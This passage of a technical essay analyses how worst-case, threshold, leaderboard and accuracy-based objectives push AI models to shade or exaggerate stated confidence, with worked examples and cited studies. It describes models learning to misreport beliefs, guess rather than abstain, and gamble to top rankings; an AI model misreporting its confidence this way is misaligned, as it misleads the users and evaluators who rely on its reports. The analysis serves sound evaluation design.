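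Under the minimum, the best common report is the probability that all the answers are right, even when the answers are correlated. If five answers with a belief of 0.9 are always right or wrong together, that probability is also 0.9, so the honest report is best. Correlation therefore makes the shading milder here, though it made the shading worse under an exponential curve, because the five answers no longer have separate chances to be wrong.

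### The worst fraction of outcomes

Averaging the worst fraction γ of the scores is less extreme than keeping only the lowest score. People in finance and machine learning call this average the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Laguel, Malick and Harchaoui (2022), in *Superquantile-based learning*, call it the superquantile and describe it as a way to protect a model when the mix of cases changes between training and use.

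Take 100 items with a belief of 0.9 and let γ be 0.5. With a report above 0.5, the 10 wrong answers have the lowest scores, so the worst 50 consist of those 10 and 40 right answers. Among the scores that count, 80% are for right answers, and the best report is 0.8. In general, for a belief above 0.5, it is the larger of 0.5 and

1 − (1 − p)/γ.

If a model's belief is 0.75, the worst-scoring 50 of 100 answers include 25 wrong and 25 right, so it learns to report 0.5. A belief of 0.6 also leads to a report of 0.5. While the report is above 0.5, the worst 50 contain 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones, which pushes the report down toward 0.2. Once it falls below 0.5, right answers score lower than wrong ones and fill the worst 50, which pushes the report back up.

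At γ = 0.5, the model reports 0.5 for every belief from 0.25 to 0.75, so readers can't tell which of these beliefs it holds. This range runs from γ/2 to 1 − γ/2, so it widens as γ shrinks. *Evolving with Open Worlds* publishes an average over the worst 10% of questions. If a developer trained a model on that average alone, the model would report 0.5 for every belief from 0.05 to 0.95, and 0.9 for a belief of 0.99.

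These figures hold if all the items have the same belief, or if the developer takes the worst fraction for each item separately. In a mixed set, the map from belief to best report differs. Suppose 300 of 1,000 items have a belief of 0.7, the other 700 have a belief of 0.95, and only the worst 500 Brier scores count. The best report for the first group is still 0.7, because all 300 of its items are among the worst 500 whether the model gets them right or wrong. The other 200 scores that count come from the second group, and they are 35 wrong answers and 165 right ones. The best report for that group is therefore 165/200, or 0.825.

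A formula from Laguel and colleagues explains this result. In terms of scores, the average of the worst fraction is the highest value, over all thresholds c, of

c − (1/γ) × the average of max(c − score, 0).

When the threshold c is set at its best value, scores above c don't count. Raising a report past the point where a right answer scores c therefore gains nothing and lowers the score for a wrong answer. Up to that point, both outcomes count fully, so the best report is the belief itself, limited by a ceiling and a matching floor that depend on the whole set of questions. If every belief in the set is 0.7, the ceiling falls to 0.5. The best report for a belief of 0.7 can therefore be 0.7 or 0.5, depending on which other questions the developer included.

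### The worst-scoring group

A developer can also divide the questions into groups, such as topics or languages, and maximise the average score of the group that does worst. *Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains classifiers this way. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes the method for cases where the developer knows each example's group during training but the model isn't given it in use. The aim is to do well on any mixture of the groups. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss.

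Each group's average is an average of proper scores, so if the model can tell the groups apart, honest reports give every group, including the worst, its highest possible average. Other reports can also maximize the worst group's average. For example, if the model's belief is 0.9 for items in one group and 0.6 for items in the other, honest Brier scores average −0.09 and −0.24. The easier group's average can fall by up to 0.15 before that group becomes the worst, so any report from 0.52 to 1 on the easier items leaves the objective unchanged. Adding even a small multiple of the overall average to the objective would make honest reporting the only optimum.

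If the model cannot tell the groups apart, it must report the same confidence for both. At a report of 0.6, the harder group averages −0.24, its best possible result, and the easier group averages −0.18. The worst-case score is therefore highest at 0.6, while the average over two groups of equal size is highest at 0.75. If the model's beliefs for the two groups are on opposite sides of 0.5, the worst-case score is highest at 0.5.

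Developers often do not know the groups, and *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains why they may then use the worst fraction of items instead. The average loss of the worst fraction is an upper bound on the loss of any group of that size, so lowering it limits the loss of every such group. But minimising it can make the reported confidence too low, because the worst items are selected after their outcomes are known and can include errors from every group. In the example with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6, averaging the worst half makes 0.5 the best report for both groups, even if the model can tell them apart perfectly.

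### Worst cases as honest reports for another population

All four aggregates lead to reports that would be honest in some other population, as the table shows for a belief of 0.9.

| Aggregate | Population in which the report is honest | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome of one item | Right and wrong answers are equally common | 0.5 |
| Lowest of five independent scores | Each set counts as one item, right only if all five answers are | 0.59 |
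| Average of the worst half | Wrong answers count 2 times, right answers 0.89 times | 0.8 |
| Worse of two groups the model cannot tell apart | Only the group with a belief of 0.6 | 0.6 |

Grünwald and Dawid (2004) prove a general theorem behind this pattern in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. Their forecaster knows only that the true distribution belongs to some set, and wants the best guaranteed expected score. Under broad conditions, the best report is the one that would be honest if the true distribution were the one with the highest entropy in the set. Entropy here means the expected loss of an honest forecaster, so it depends on the scoring rule. For the Brier score it is p(1 − p).

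To prove this for a single probability, suppose the belief lies between 0.6 and 0.9. A report of 0.6 scores more for a right answer than for a wrong one, so its expected score is lowest, at −0.24, when the belief is 0.6. Any other report would average less than −0.24 if the belief were 0.6, so 0.6 has the highest worst-case expected score. If the range includes 0.5, the same reasoning shows that the best worst-case report is 0.5.

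*Proper Scoring Rules for General Decision Models* (Chambers, 2017) considers forecasters who hold a set of probabilities and maximize their lowest expected score across that set. Such a forecaster always reports a probability from the set, and each probability in the set is the one reported under some scoring rule. The choice of proper rule therefore affects the best report here, though it does not under a plain average. If the set runs from 0.3 to 0.9, the forecaster reports 0.5 under the Brier score, but 0.3 under the Brier score plus a point for a right answer. The paper also proves that no scoring rule is proper for these forecasters in general.

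In *rank-dependent utility*, a related economic model of human choice, people weight outcomes by their rank from worst to best. If a right answer is the better outcome, it gets a weight W(p) instead of its probability p, and a wrong answer gets 1 − W(p). Carvalho proves that such people report these weights even if the scoring rule is adjusted for the curvature of their utility. Using published estimates of how people weight probabilities, he calculates that someone with a belief of 0.8 reports 0.607 if all scores are positive and 0.743 if all are negative. Adding a constant to every score can change the report because people weight gains and losses differently.

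Two of the worst-case aggregates use the same formula with different weights. For the lowest of n independent scores with equal beliefs, W(p) = pⁿ. For the worst fraction γ of items with equal beliefs, W(p) is the larger of 0 and 1 − (1 − p)/γ. The reports stop at 0.5 because the ranking of the two outcomes reverses there. Carvalho describes how to avoid this by adding enough to one outcome's score that the outcome always ranks higher.

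The reward of Damani and colleagues adds a point for a right answer, which has this effect and so removes the stop at 0.5. With the lowest of five scores, a belief of 0.75 then becomes a report of 0.24. With worst-fraction weights at γ = 0.5, a belief of 0.6 becomes a report of 0.2, and every belief up to 0.5 becomes a report of 0. The report under the lowest score is pⁿ, which always rises with p, so anyone who knows n and that all the beliefs are equal can recover the belief. Under the worst-fraction weights, the lower beliefs still can't be recovered because they all produce the same report.

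### Between the average and the maximum

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study an objective that moves smoothly from the average loss to the largest one. For N items it is

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t × loss)].

As t approaches 0, this aggregate becomes the average loss, and as t grows without limit, it becomes the maximum loss. Li and colleagues also show that it can smoothly approximate the tail probability of the losses, which is the share of losses above a given level.

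If the loss is the negative of a proper score, minimising the tilted loss is the same as maximising the exponential utility of each item's score, with α = t, so the best reports are the same as for the exponential curve. Unlike the worst fraction, a tilted loss with a finite positive t gives every belief a different report, but the differences can be too small to use in practice. At t = 20 under the Brier score, the best report for a belief of 0.9 is 0.55, so a model that states whole percentages has only six values, 50% to 55%, for all beliefs from 0.5 to 0.9.

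Negative values of t reduce the influence of the largest losses, which can help when some labels are wrong. They also reward risk, so a developer who uses a negative t for noisy labels would push confidence reports toward 0 or 1.

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a worst-case objective to language-model training. Ren and colleagues argue that maximising average correctness makes a model concentrate on solutions it already knows. They also point out that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when every sampled answer is wrong, since all the advantages are then zero. *RiskPO* samples G responses to each of B questions and shuffles them into G bundles, each with one response per question. A bundle's score is its number of right answers. The lowest-scoring share α of bundles gets weight 1 + ω, bundles between the shares α and β get weight 1, and the rest get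 weight 0. Ren and colleagues report better results than GRPO on mathematics, code and questions with images, for single answers and for the best of several.

*RiskPO* rewards only correctness, so it does not determine a best confidence report. It would if a developer added Brier scores for confidence to the bundle scores. For example, take bundles of five independent items, where the model believes it has a 0.9 chance of getting each one right, and let α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and ω = 1. The weighted share of correct answers among the items that count is 84%, so the best report is 0.84.

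The best report also depends on bundle size, an engineering choice that has nothing to do with confidence. If only the worst half of bundles counts, the best report for a belief of 0.9 is 0.80 with five items per bundle, 0.83 with ten and 0.88 with 100. Luck evens out in larger bundles, so the worst half differs less from the rest.

### Measured calibration

The best measurements come from ordinary classifiers, which output class probabilities rather than written confidence reports. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the worst group. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for training on the average loss, group DRO and training on the worst fraction, when group labels were available.

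| Dataset | Average loss | Group DRO | Worst fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 0.129 | 0.091 | 0.082 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.026 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.081 | 0.122 | 0.329 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.081 | 0.098 | 0.414 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.042 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.086 | 0.211 | 0.404 |

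The largest errors for the worst fraction are close to what the theory predicts for a small γ. On MultiNLI, which has three classes, the model was right 75.1% of the time. If it was underconfident throughout, its error of 0.414 implies an average confidence of 33.7%, barely above the one third it would report if it treated all classes as equally likely. The error of 0.329 on CivilComments is also about what a model would get by reporting a confidence of 0.5 on nearly everything.

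Yet on CivilComments the model ranked comments almost as well as the ordinary model, with an AUROC of 0.898 against 0.900. Its outputs probably still differed slightly because training stopped short of the exact optimum, where many of them would be equal. On MultiNLI, the model also lost some of its ranking ability, with AUROC falling from 0.936 to 0.863.

In the table, Group DRO did the most damage on the clinical notes, and the way it defines groups may explain why. In these benchmarks, a group usually combines an attribute with the true class, such as patients of one kind who died. The class is not one of the model's inputs, so the model cannot distinguish groups that differ only in class. The accuracy figures suggest that about one patient in ten died. At that rate, an objective that gives both classes equal weight multiplies the odds of death by nine, so the model reports a true risk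 of 0.1 as 0.5.

Two simpler methods that only rebalance the data also raised the error on these notes, from 0.021 to 0.141 and 0.188, which supports this explanation. The AUROC under group DRO was 0.850, close to the 0.853 for ordinary training, as expected if group DRO shifted the probabilities without changing their order. A confidence benchmark would have the same problem if it grouped questions by whether the model answered them correctly and reported the worse of the two averages.

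A worst-case objective can also improve calibration, as happened on Waterbirds. The improvement probably came partly from higher accuracy, which rose from 84.1% to 88.8% with group DRO and to 89.8% with the worst-fraction objective. If the ordinary model was overconfident, shading the reported confidence would also have helped, but only by offsetting that error.

Developers who want reliable uncertainty estimates for every group may gain more from adjusting a model's outputs than from changing its training objective. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) studied prediction sets, lists of labels meant to include the true one 90% of the time. They tested five training methods on Waterbirds and CelebA with four image networks. In one case, an ordinary model with a single threshold for all groups included the true label for 89%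 of all images but only 51% of waterbirds photographed on land.

With a shared threshold, the worst group's coverage differed by up to 35.8 percentage points between training methods. With a separate threshold for each group, the difference was at most 2.4 points, and most of the coverage shortfall disappeared under every method. Coverage differs from calibration of a stated probability, so the result may not fully apply to confidence reports. Setting separate thresholds also requires data with group labels.

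## Pass marks, rankings and prizes

Some objectives depend only on whether the total score crosses a threshold, such as the pass mark on a test or the score needed for first place on a leaderboard. The reward is then a step function of the total. A model that expects to finish above the threshold has reason to avoid risk, and one that expects to finish below it has reason to take risks.

### A fixed pass mark

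Suppose a model has a belief p on each of n independent items and gives the same report r to all of them. Let m(r) be the mean score on one item, s(r) its standard deviation, and c the pass mark per item. The total then has mean n × m(r) and standard deviation √n × s(r). With many items it roughly follows a bell curve, so the chance of passing rises with

√n × (m(r) − c) / s(r).

The mean is at its peak at the honest report, so a small change in r barely lowers it. The change has a larger effect on s(r), which equals √(p(1 − p)) × |S₁(r) − S₀(r)| and shrinks as r moves toward 0.5. If the expected score is above the pass mark, m(r) − c is positive and a smaller s(r) raises the ratio, so shading r toward 0.5 helps. If the expected score is below the pass mark, the ratio is negative and a larger s(r) brings it closer to zero, so exaggerating r away from 0.5 helps.

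The score 1 − (r − x)² is one minus the Brier score, so it runs from 0 to 1. A model that has a belief of 0.8 on every item and reports it honestly averages 0.84.

| Report | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio, pass mark 0.80 | Ratio, pass mark 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.834 | 0.176 | 0.191 | −0.264 |
| 0.80 | 0.840 | 0.240 | 0.167 | −0.167 |
| 0.86 | 0.836 | 0.288 | 0.126 | −0.151 |

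The best common report is about 0.72 for the lower pass mark and about 0.86 for the higher one. The factor √n multiplies every ratio equally, so the best report is the same for 100 items as for 10,000.

A second way to solve the problem gives the exact answer. If every report is r, the total depends only on how many answers are right, and the model passes when the share of right answers is at least

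(c − S₀(r)) / (S₁(r) − S₀(r)).

With a pass mark of 0.80, honest reports of 0.8 need 73.3% right and reports of 0.72 need 72.4%. The model should choose the report that makes this share smallest, and the belief does not appear in the formula. For this score the solution is

r = ½(1 + √(4c − 3)),

the belief at which an honest reporter would average exactly the pass mark. A model with a belief of 0.75 throughout and a model with a belief of 0.95 throughout should therefore both report 0.72. Readers learn the pass mark from these reports, and nothing about what the model knows. At a pass mark of 0.75 the formula gives 0.5, which makes sense because reporting 0.5 everywhere guarantees a score of 0.75.

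The gain from distorting reported confidence is small in these examples. On 100 items with the lower pass mark, the honest model needs 74 right answers and passes 94.4% of the time, while any report between 0.68 and 0.78 needs only 73 and passes 96.6% of the time. With the higher pass mark, exaggerating gives no advantage on 100 items, because reports of 0.80 and 0.86 both need 87 right answers. On 200 items, it raises the chance of passing from 0.6% to 1.1%.

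With a fixed pass mark, lengthening the test doesn't change the best report, but it can remove most of the benefit of switching to it from an honest one. On 1,000 items with a pass mark of 0.80, the honest model fails less than once in a million tests, so training would give it almost no signal to change. Distortion matters most when the outcome is in doubt. If the pass mark is always one standard deviation of the total score below the honest model's mean, the best report is lower than the belief by about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the belief and n is the number of items. For a belief of 0.8, that is 0.04 with 100 items and 0.004 with 10,000. A longer test therefore reduces the distortion if the pass mark per item moves closer to the honest mean as the test grows, as it may in a contest between similar rivals.

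### How the pass mark sets the risk aversion

Real tests mix easy and hard items, and the general result that covers them comes from finance. A fund manager may care mainly about not falling short of a benchmark. If the portfolio's expected return is above the benchmark, the chance that its average return falls short shrinks exponentially over time, and the manager wants it to shrink as fast as possible. Stutzer (2000), in *A Large Deviations Approach to Portfolio Analysis*, shows that the portfolio that does this also maximises an expected exponential utility. The same optimisation determines the risk aversion α, so the manager does not choose it separately. Stutzer (2011), in *Portfolio choice with endogenous utility*, a reprint of a 2003 paper, gives the matching result for growth rates, with power utility in place of exponential utility.

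The same argument applies to scores. For any positive α, the chance that the total T is at or below nc is at most the expected value of e^(−α(T − nc)). With many items, the smallest such bound gives the correct rate at which this chance declines. For a given α, the reports that minimise the bound are those that maximise exponential utility. The best reports therefore follow the Brier score's reporting map for exponential utility, with one value of α for the whole test. The best α makes the average score equal the pass mark in the reweighted population where those reports are honest. For the Brier score, this means the average of r(1 − r) in that population must equal 1 − c.

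If the model's belief is 0.8 on every item, α is about 0.95 for a pass mark of 0.80 and −0.60 for a pass mark of 0.88. If its belief is 0.9 on half the items and 0.7 on the other half, a pass mark of 0.80 leads it to report 0.79 and 0.62. Items with higher beliefs still get higher reports within the test, but the size of the distortion depends on the other items. If every item had a belief of 0.9, the model would report 0.72 for each instead of 0.79. Under a fixed pass mark, a more capable model has a larger margin above the mark, so it reports confidence further below its beliefs.

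Pham (2014), in *Long time asymptotics for optimal investment*, reviews the problems of minimising the chance of falling below a modest target and maximising the chance of beating an ambitious one. The target determines the sign and size of the extra risk aversion. In Pham's simplest example, an investor divides money between cash and one stock. In both problems, the best share to hold in the stock is √(2 × target) divided by the stock's volatility. The stock's expected return drops out of the formula, as the belief did above. If the target is below zero growth, the investor can hold only cash and never miss it, which corresponds to reporting 0.5 everywhere.

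### Drawing the pass mark at random

An evaluator who must give a single verdict can still make honest reporting the best strategy by drawing the pass mark at random. Suppose the total can lie anywhere from 0 to n, and the evaluator draws the pass mark uniformly from that range, independently of the reports and outcomes. A total of T passes with probability T/n, so the overall chance of passing is E[T]/n. Honest reports maximise the expected total, so they also maximise the chance of passing. In the example, the honest model passes 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.4% for reports of 0.72 and 83.6% for reports of 0.86.

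The lottery also removes the effect of any curved utility. Passing and failing are the only possible results, so a reporter who prefers to pass wants the highest chance of passing, however risk-averse they are. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, credit Karni, Lambert, and Hossain and Okui with using lotteries for this purpose earlier.

But a random pass mark does little to separate honest models from uninformative ones. A model that reports 0.5 on everything passes 75% of the time, compared with 84% for the honest model. Drawing the pass mark from between 0.75 and 1 per item lowers those rates to 0% and 36%, and honest reports remain best as long as the total almost never leaves that range. Near the ends of the range, the objective flattens again and the incentives to misreport return. In training, a developer would do better to maximise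 the total directly, because honest reports are still best and there is less noise.

### Rivals as a moving pass mark

In a contest, the pass mark is whatever score the rivals achieve. It is random but rarely uniform, and it depends on the same outcomes as the reporter's own score. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with one event and two forecasters, who believe the event has a 0.8 and a 0.9 chance of happening. If both report honestly, the forecaster at 0.8 wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 0.2 chance. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has a 0.8 chance.

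Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model forecasters who care about their score and about beating someone else. These forecasters typically do best to exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1, so they look overconfident even if their beliefs are well calibrated. A decision maker who understands the incentive can correct for it.

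Over many events, the best response can instead be to report a number right next to the rival's, on the side of the forecaster's own belief. Suppose a forecaster has a belief of 0.8 on each of 100 independent events and knows that the only rival will report 0.9 on all of them. Under the Brier score, a report r below 0.9 wins if the share of events that happen is below (r + 0.9)/2. An honest report therefore wins if fewer than 85 events happen, which has a probability of 87%, while a report of 0.89 wins if fewer than 89.5 happen, which has a probability of 99%. Against a rival who reports 0.6 throughout, the best report in whole percentages is 0.61. In both cases, a reader can infer more about the rival's report than about the events from the forecaster's report.

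This kind of copying no longer works in a large field. To come first, a forecaster has to beat the highest of many totals, so even a good one should expect to lose, and a gamble offers the best chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes the same incentive, under which forecasters may accept a lower expected score in return for more variance. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that it also helps to be different, because a forecaster who predicts a surprise can win alone instead of sharing the credit with everyone who predicted the likely scenario.

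Sempere and Lawsen also measured the gain from distorting forecasts by simulating a forecaster who knows the true distributions, competes with 30 others on five numerical questions, and wants to finish in the top three. The forecaster succeeded 13.46% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% with one distorted, and 17.3% with two distorted. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulations, so its standard error is about half a percentage point. The gain from the first distortion is probably real, though somewhat inflated because they picked the best of many settings. The further gain from the second could be chance. After roughly ten questions, the incentive to distort one forecast was much weaker.

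### What contestants do

Some forecasters follow these incentives. In 2017 the statistician Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict the US college basketball tournament on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The contest had more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article from Landgraf's employer, Battelle. In an interview reprinted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf describes modelling the games and rivals' likely forecasts, simulating 10,000 leaderboards, and choosing the pair of entries that most often reached the top five. The estimated chance of a prize was 15% with the most accurate forecast and 25% with the optimised pair.

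Part of that gain may come from having two entries. In *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*, Lopez describes entering one model twice, with one finalist certain to win in the first entry and the other certain to win in the second, and estimates that this roughly doubled the chance of winning. Lopez, who won the 2014 contest with a colleague, also estimates that predicting a single first-round upset with certainty would have raised their chance from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. Kaggle used the log score, which heavily penalizes confident errors, but this did not deter gamblers because finishing last was no worse than finishing sixth. One team that picked upsets came third in 2016 and was heading for the bottom 15 in each of the next two years.

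A win is therefore weak evidence of skill in some contests. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for contestants who make random errors and do not gamble on purpose. In its model, winning is strong evidence of superior ability only if the better forecasters' predictions are not reliably close to the true probabilities. Rankings also depend on the scoring rule. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, the true probability is 0.7 and two forecasters report 0.9 and 0.51. On average, the report of 0.51 ranks higher under the Brier score, but 0.9 ranks higher under the spherical score, which is also strictly proper.

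### Leaderboards for AI forecasters

A benchmark can use a strictly proper score and still reward gambling if its users look only at which model came first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen when many questions depend on one event whose result is unknown, such as an election. An honest model averages its forecasts over both possible results. A model that treats one result as certain does very well if it is right and very badly if it is wrong.

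Suppose an election has two equally likely results, and each of 100 questions has a 0.9 probability of resolving yes under one result and 0.1 under the other. The honest report is 0.5 on every question, for a Brier score of −0.25. A model that bets on one result, by reporting the probabilities that would hold under it, averages about −0.09 if it guesses correctly and −0.73 if it doesn't, or −0.41 overall. Its forecasts are much worse on average, but it beats every honest model half the time. If two models bet on opposite results, one of them comes first whichever result occurs. Adding more questions about the same election doesn't fix this, because the answers all depend on the same result.

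If developers test many systems with different biases and keep the one that ranks highest, they favour overconfident systems that got lucky, even if none was gambling on purpose. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models make such consistent bets, since their forecasts are not very consistent with one another. They could not show that gambling had inflated any published result, and they did not train a model on its rank. The argument that AI leaderboards reward overconfidence therefore rests on theory and on human contests.

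They suggest testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single event decides the outcome. With five independent elections instead of one, the betting model beats the honest one only if it guesses at least four correctly, so its chance of winning falls from 50% to 19%.

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, records forecasts on a blockchain before the outcomes are known and evaluates them with proper scoring rules. The paper says this tests forecasting ability rather than risk appetite, because only calibrated beliefs maximise the expected score. That holds for agents that maximise their expected score, but risk appetite matters when an agent aims to top the table or a developer picks whichever agent does.

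### Lotteries that keep competitions honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic competition can make honesty strictly best. With m yes-or-no events, there are 2^m possible combinations of outcomes. If the rivals' reports are fixed, each report a forecaster could make wins under some of these combinations and loses under the rest. There are only finitely many ways to divide the combinations into wins and losses, but infinitely many possible reports, so two different reports must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster whose belief matches one of them has the same chance of winning with the other. The same counting argument applies to a fixed pass mark, which is why every report from 0.68 to 0.78 tied in the earlier example.

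Their solution is to let the scores determine each forecaster's chance of winning. The Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, uses a strictly proper score between 0 and 1 and works as follows for one event with n forecasters:

1. Each forecaster starts with a chance of 1/n.
2. The organiser adds 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others.
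3. The organiser draws the winner at random with these chances.

The differences between each forecaster's score and the average of the others' scores add up to zero, so the chances of winning add up to 1. No chance is negative, because no score is more than 1 below the others' average. When the two forecasters report 0.8 and 0.9, the one who reports 0.8 wins 48.5% of the time if the event happens and 58.5% of the time if it doesn't. She believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, so she expects to win 50.5% of the time. If she exaggerates her report to 0.95, that drops to 49.4%.

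When there are several events, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them. Honesty remains strictly best even when the events are correlated, because the overall chance is still an average of proper scores. However, the prize is awarded very randomly. With n forecasters, no one's chance can exceed 2/n, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster facing very poor rivals wins at most 2% of the time.

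The independent-event version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Counting wins brings back a threshold, but it doesn't reward dishonest reports if the forecaster treats the events as independent. A better chance of winning any one lottery then always improves the chance of winning the prize, and an honest report gives the best chance in each lottery. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize.

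I-ELF can need many events to pick the better forecaster. Suppose the true probability is always 0.8, and one forecaster always reports 0.8 while another reports 0.9. I-ELF needs about 27,000 independent events to pick the better one 95% of the time, while comparing their total Brier scores would need about 170 if both kept to those reports. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other truthful competition picks the more accurate forecaster more often than ELF. They also prove that, under similar conditions, no truthful competition can rank forecasters by an unbounded score such as the log score.

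The subtraction in ELF comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. It doesn't change a forecaster's best report, because the others' average score doesn't depend on what that forecaster reports. The average may depend on whether the event happens, but subtracting it changes the expected result of every report by the same amount.

Dividing each forecaster's score by the total of all the scores also produces chances of winning that add up to 1, but it changes the best report. Witkowski and colleagues consider a forecaster with a belief of 0.5 whose only rival always reports 1. The forecaster could report 0.5, which is honest, or 0.8. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores 0 and the forecaster is certain to win with either report. If it happens, the rival scores 1, and the forecaster's chance of winning is 0.75/1.75 with the honest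 report and 0.96/1.96 with the report of 0.8. Overall, the forecaster wins 71% of the time with the honest report and 74% with the report of 0.8. The total depends on the outcome, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of the two outcomes, much as group normalisation does in reinforcement learning.

Any multiplier correlated with the outcome causes this problem, even if the forecaster cannot influence it. In another of their examples, the rivals' reports set the scale of the score. Because those reports contain information about the event, the average scale is 0.6 when it happens and 0.448 when it doesn't. A forecaster with a belief of 0.8, or odds of 4, should report odds of 4 × 0.6/0.448, which is a probability of 0.84.

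### Pass marks as a reward for effort

So far the reporter's knowledge has been fixed. If the reporter has to work to gain knowledge, a pass mark has an advantage, because it can offer a large reward for a little more information. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, study an instructor who cannot see how hard a student works and can give a total grade of at most 1. Each task is a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Working on it takes effort c and reveals the answer with probability p; otherwise the student learns nothing.

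Suppose working on a task takes effort c, measured in units of grade, and reveals the answer with probability p. For a single task, the smallest grade that makes the work worthwhile is 2c/p for a right answer, half that for admitting ignorance, and nothing for a wrong answer. When there are many tasks and their scores are added up, each task gets only a small share of the grade. Take ten tasks, each with a 5% chance that work reveals the answer. If the instructor divides a total grade of 1 equally among them, the student will work only if the effort per task is at most 0.0025. If the student instead picks one question to answer and gets the full grade for a right answer, working on all ten gives a 40% chance of knowing at least one answer. The student will then work on all ten for an effort of up to about 0.016 per task, about six times as much.

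Hartline and colleagues prove that one of two simple rules always achieves at least a constant fraction of the best possible result. A threshold rule gives the full grade if the reports are good enough and nothing otherwise. It suits tasks where success is rare and the total is hard to predict. The other rule adds up separate scores and limits the sum to the allowed range. It suits a student who succeeds at many tasks and so has a predictable total.

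In their main model the student either knows the answer or has no idea, so the only possible beliefs are 0, 0.5 and 1, and there is no intermediate belief to shade or exaggerate. They show that an instructor can convert such a rule into one that is proper for every belief without weakening the incentive to work. But this sense of proper allows ties, so the rule may not give a student whose belief is 0.7 any reason to report 0.7 rather than 0.8. A truncated sum does give a reason, as long as the total stays within its limits. Near the upper limit, extra points may not raise the total, so the student should shade. Near the lower limit, further losses may not reduce it, so the student should exaggerate.

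## Thresholds on single questions and ratio metrics

A pass mark on the total makes the best report on one question depend on all the others. An evaluator can instead apply a threshold to each question separately and add up the results. Accuracy, which counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, is the most common score of this kind. The best report on each question then no longer depends on the others, but the model gains nothing by reporting two beliefs differently when they fall on the same side of the threshold.

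### Accuracy and the value of a guess

Under accuracy, "I don't know" earns 0 and a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proves this for every right-or-wrong grade that gives abstentions nothing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks examined in the two papers used such a grade. The tenth, WildBench, marks answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may place an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

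The 2026 version also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its higher accuracy doesn't seem to come from greater knowledge, because when the prompt prohibited abstaining, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

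### A penalty for wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes grading each question like one of Tan and colleagues' quizzes, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and stating the threshold t in the prompt. An answer with probability p of being right then earns (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, so answering beats abstaining only when p is above t. The suggested thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but that would make the threshold 2/3. Giving t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentive.

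Exams for people have long used such penalties. The proposal is new in telling the model the penalty, and in doing this in mainstream benchmarks instead of special hallucination tests. If the penalty is unstated, the ranking depends on a number the models were never given. In the SimpleQA results above, any penalty over about 0.08 would put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. Stating the penalty makes it possible for one model to be best at every threshold, by answering exactly when its belief is above t. The paper calls this *behavioral calibration*.

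At t = 0.75, a model answers if its belief is 0.76 or 0.99 and abstains if it is 0.74 or 0.01, so an observer learns only which side of 0.75 the belief is on. As a score for confidence reports, the grade is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

A pass threshold on a single question can reward a model for overstating its confidence. Suppose an evaluator asks for a confidence r and passes an item if its squared error is below 0.1. A right answer passes if (1 − r)² < 0.1, so r must be above 0.684. A wrong answer passes if r is below 0.316. Reports in between never pass. If the answer has a probability p of being right, and p is above 0.5, the best reports are those above 0.684. They all pass with probability p, so 0.69 and 1 are equally good. A model with a belief of 0.6 is certain to fail if it reports 0.6, but passes 60% of the time if it reports 0.95.

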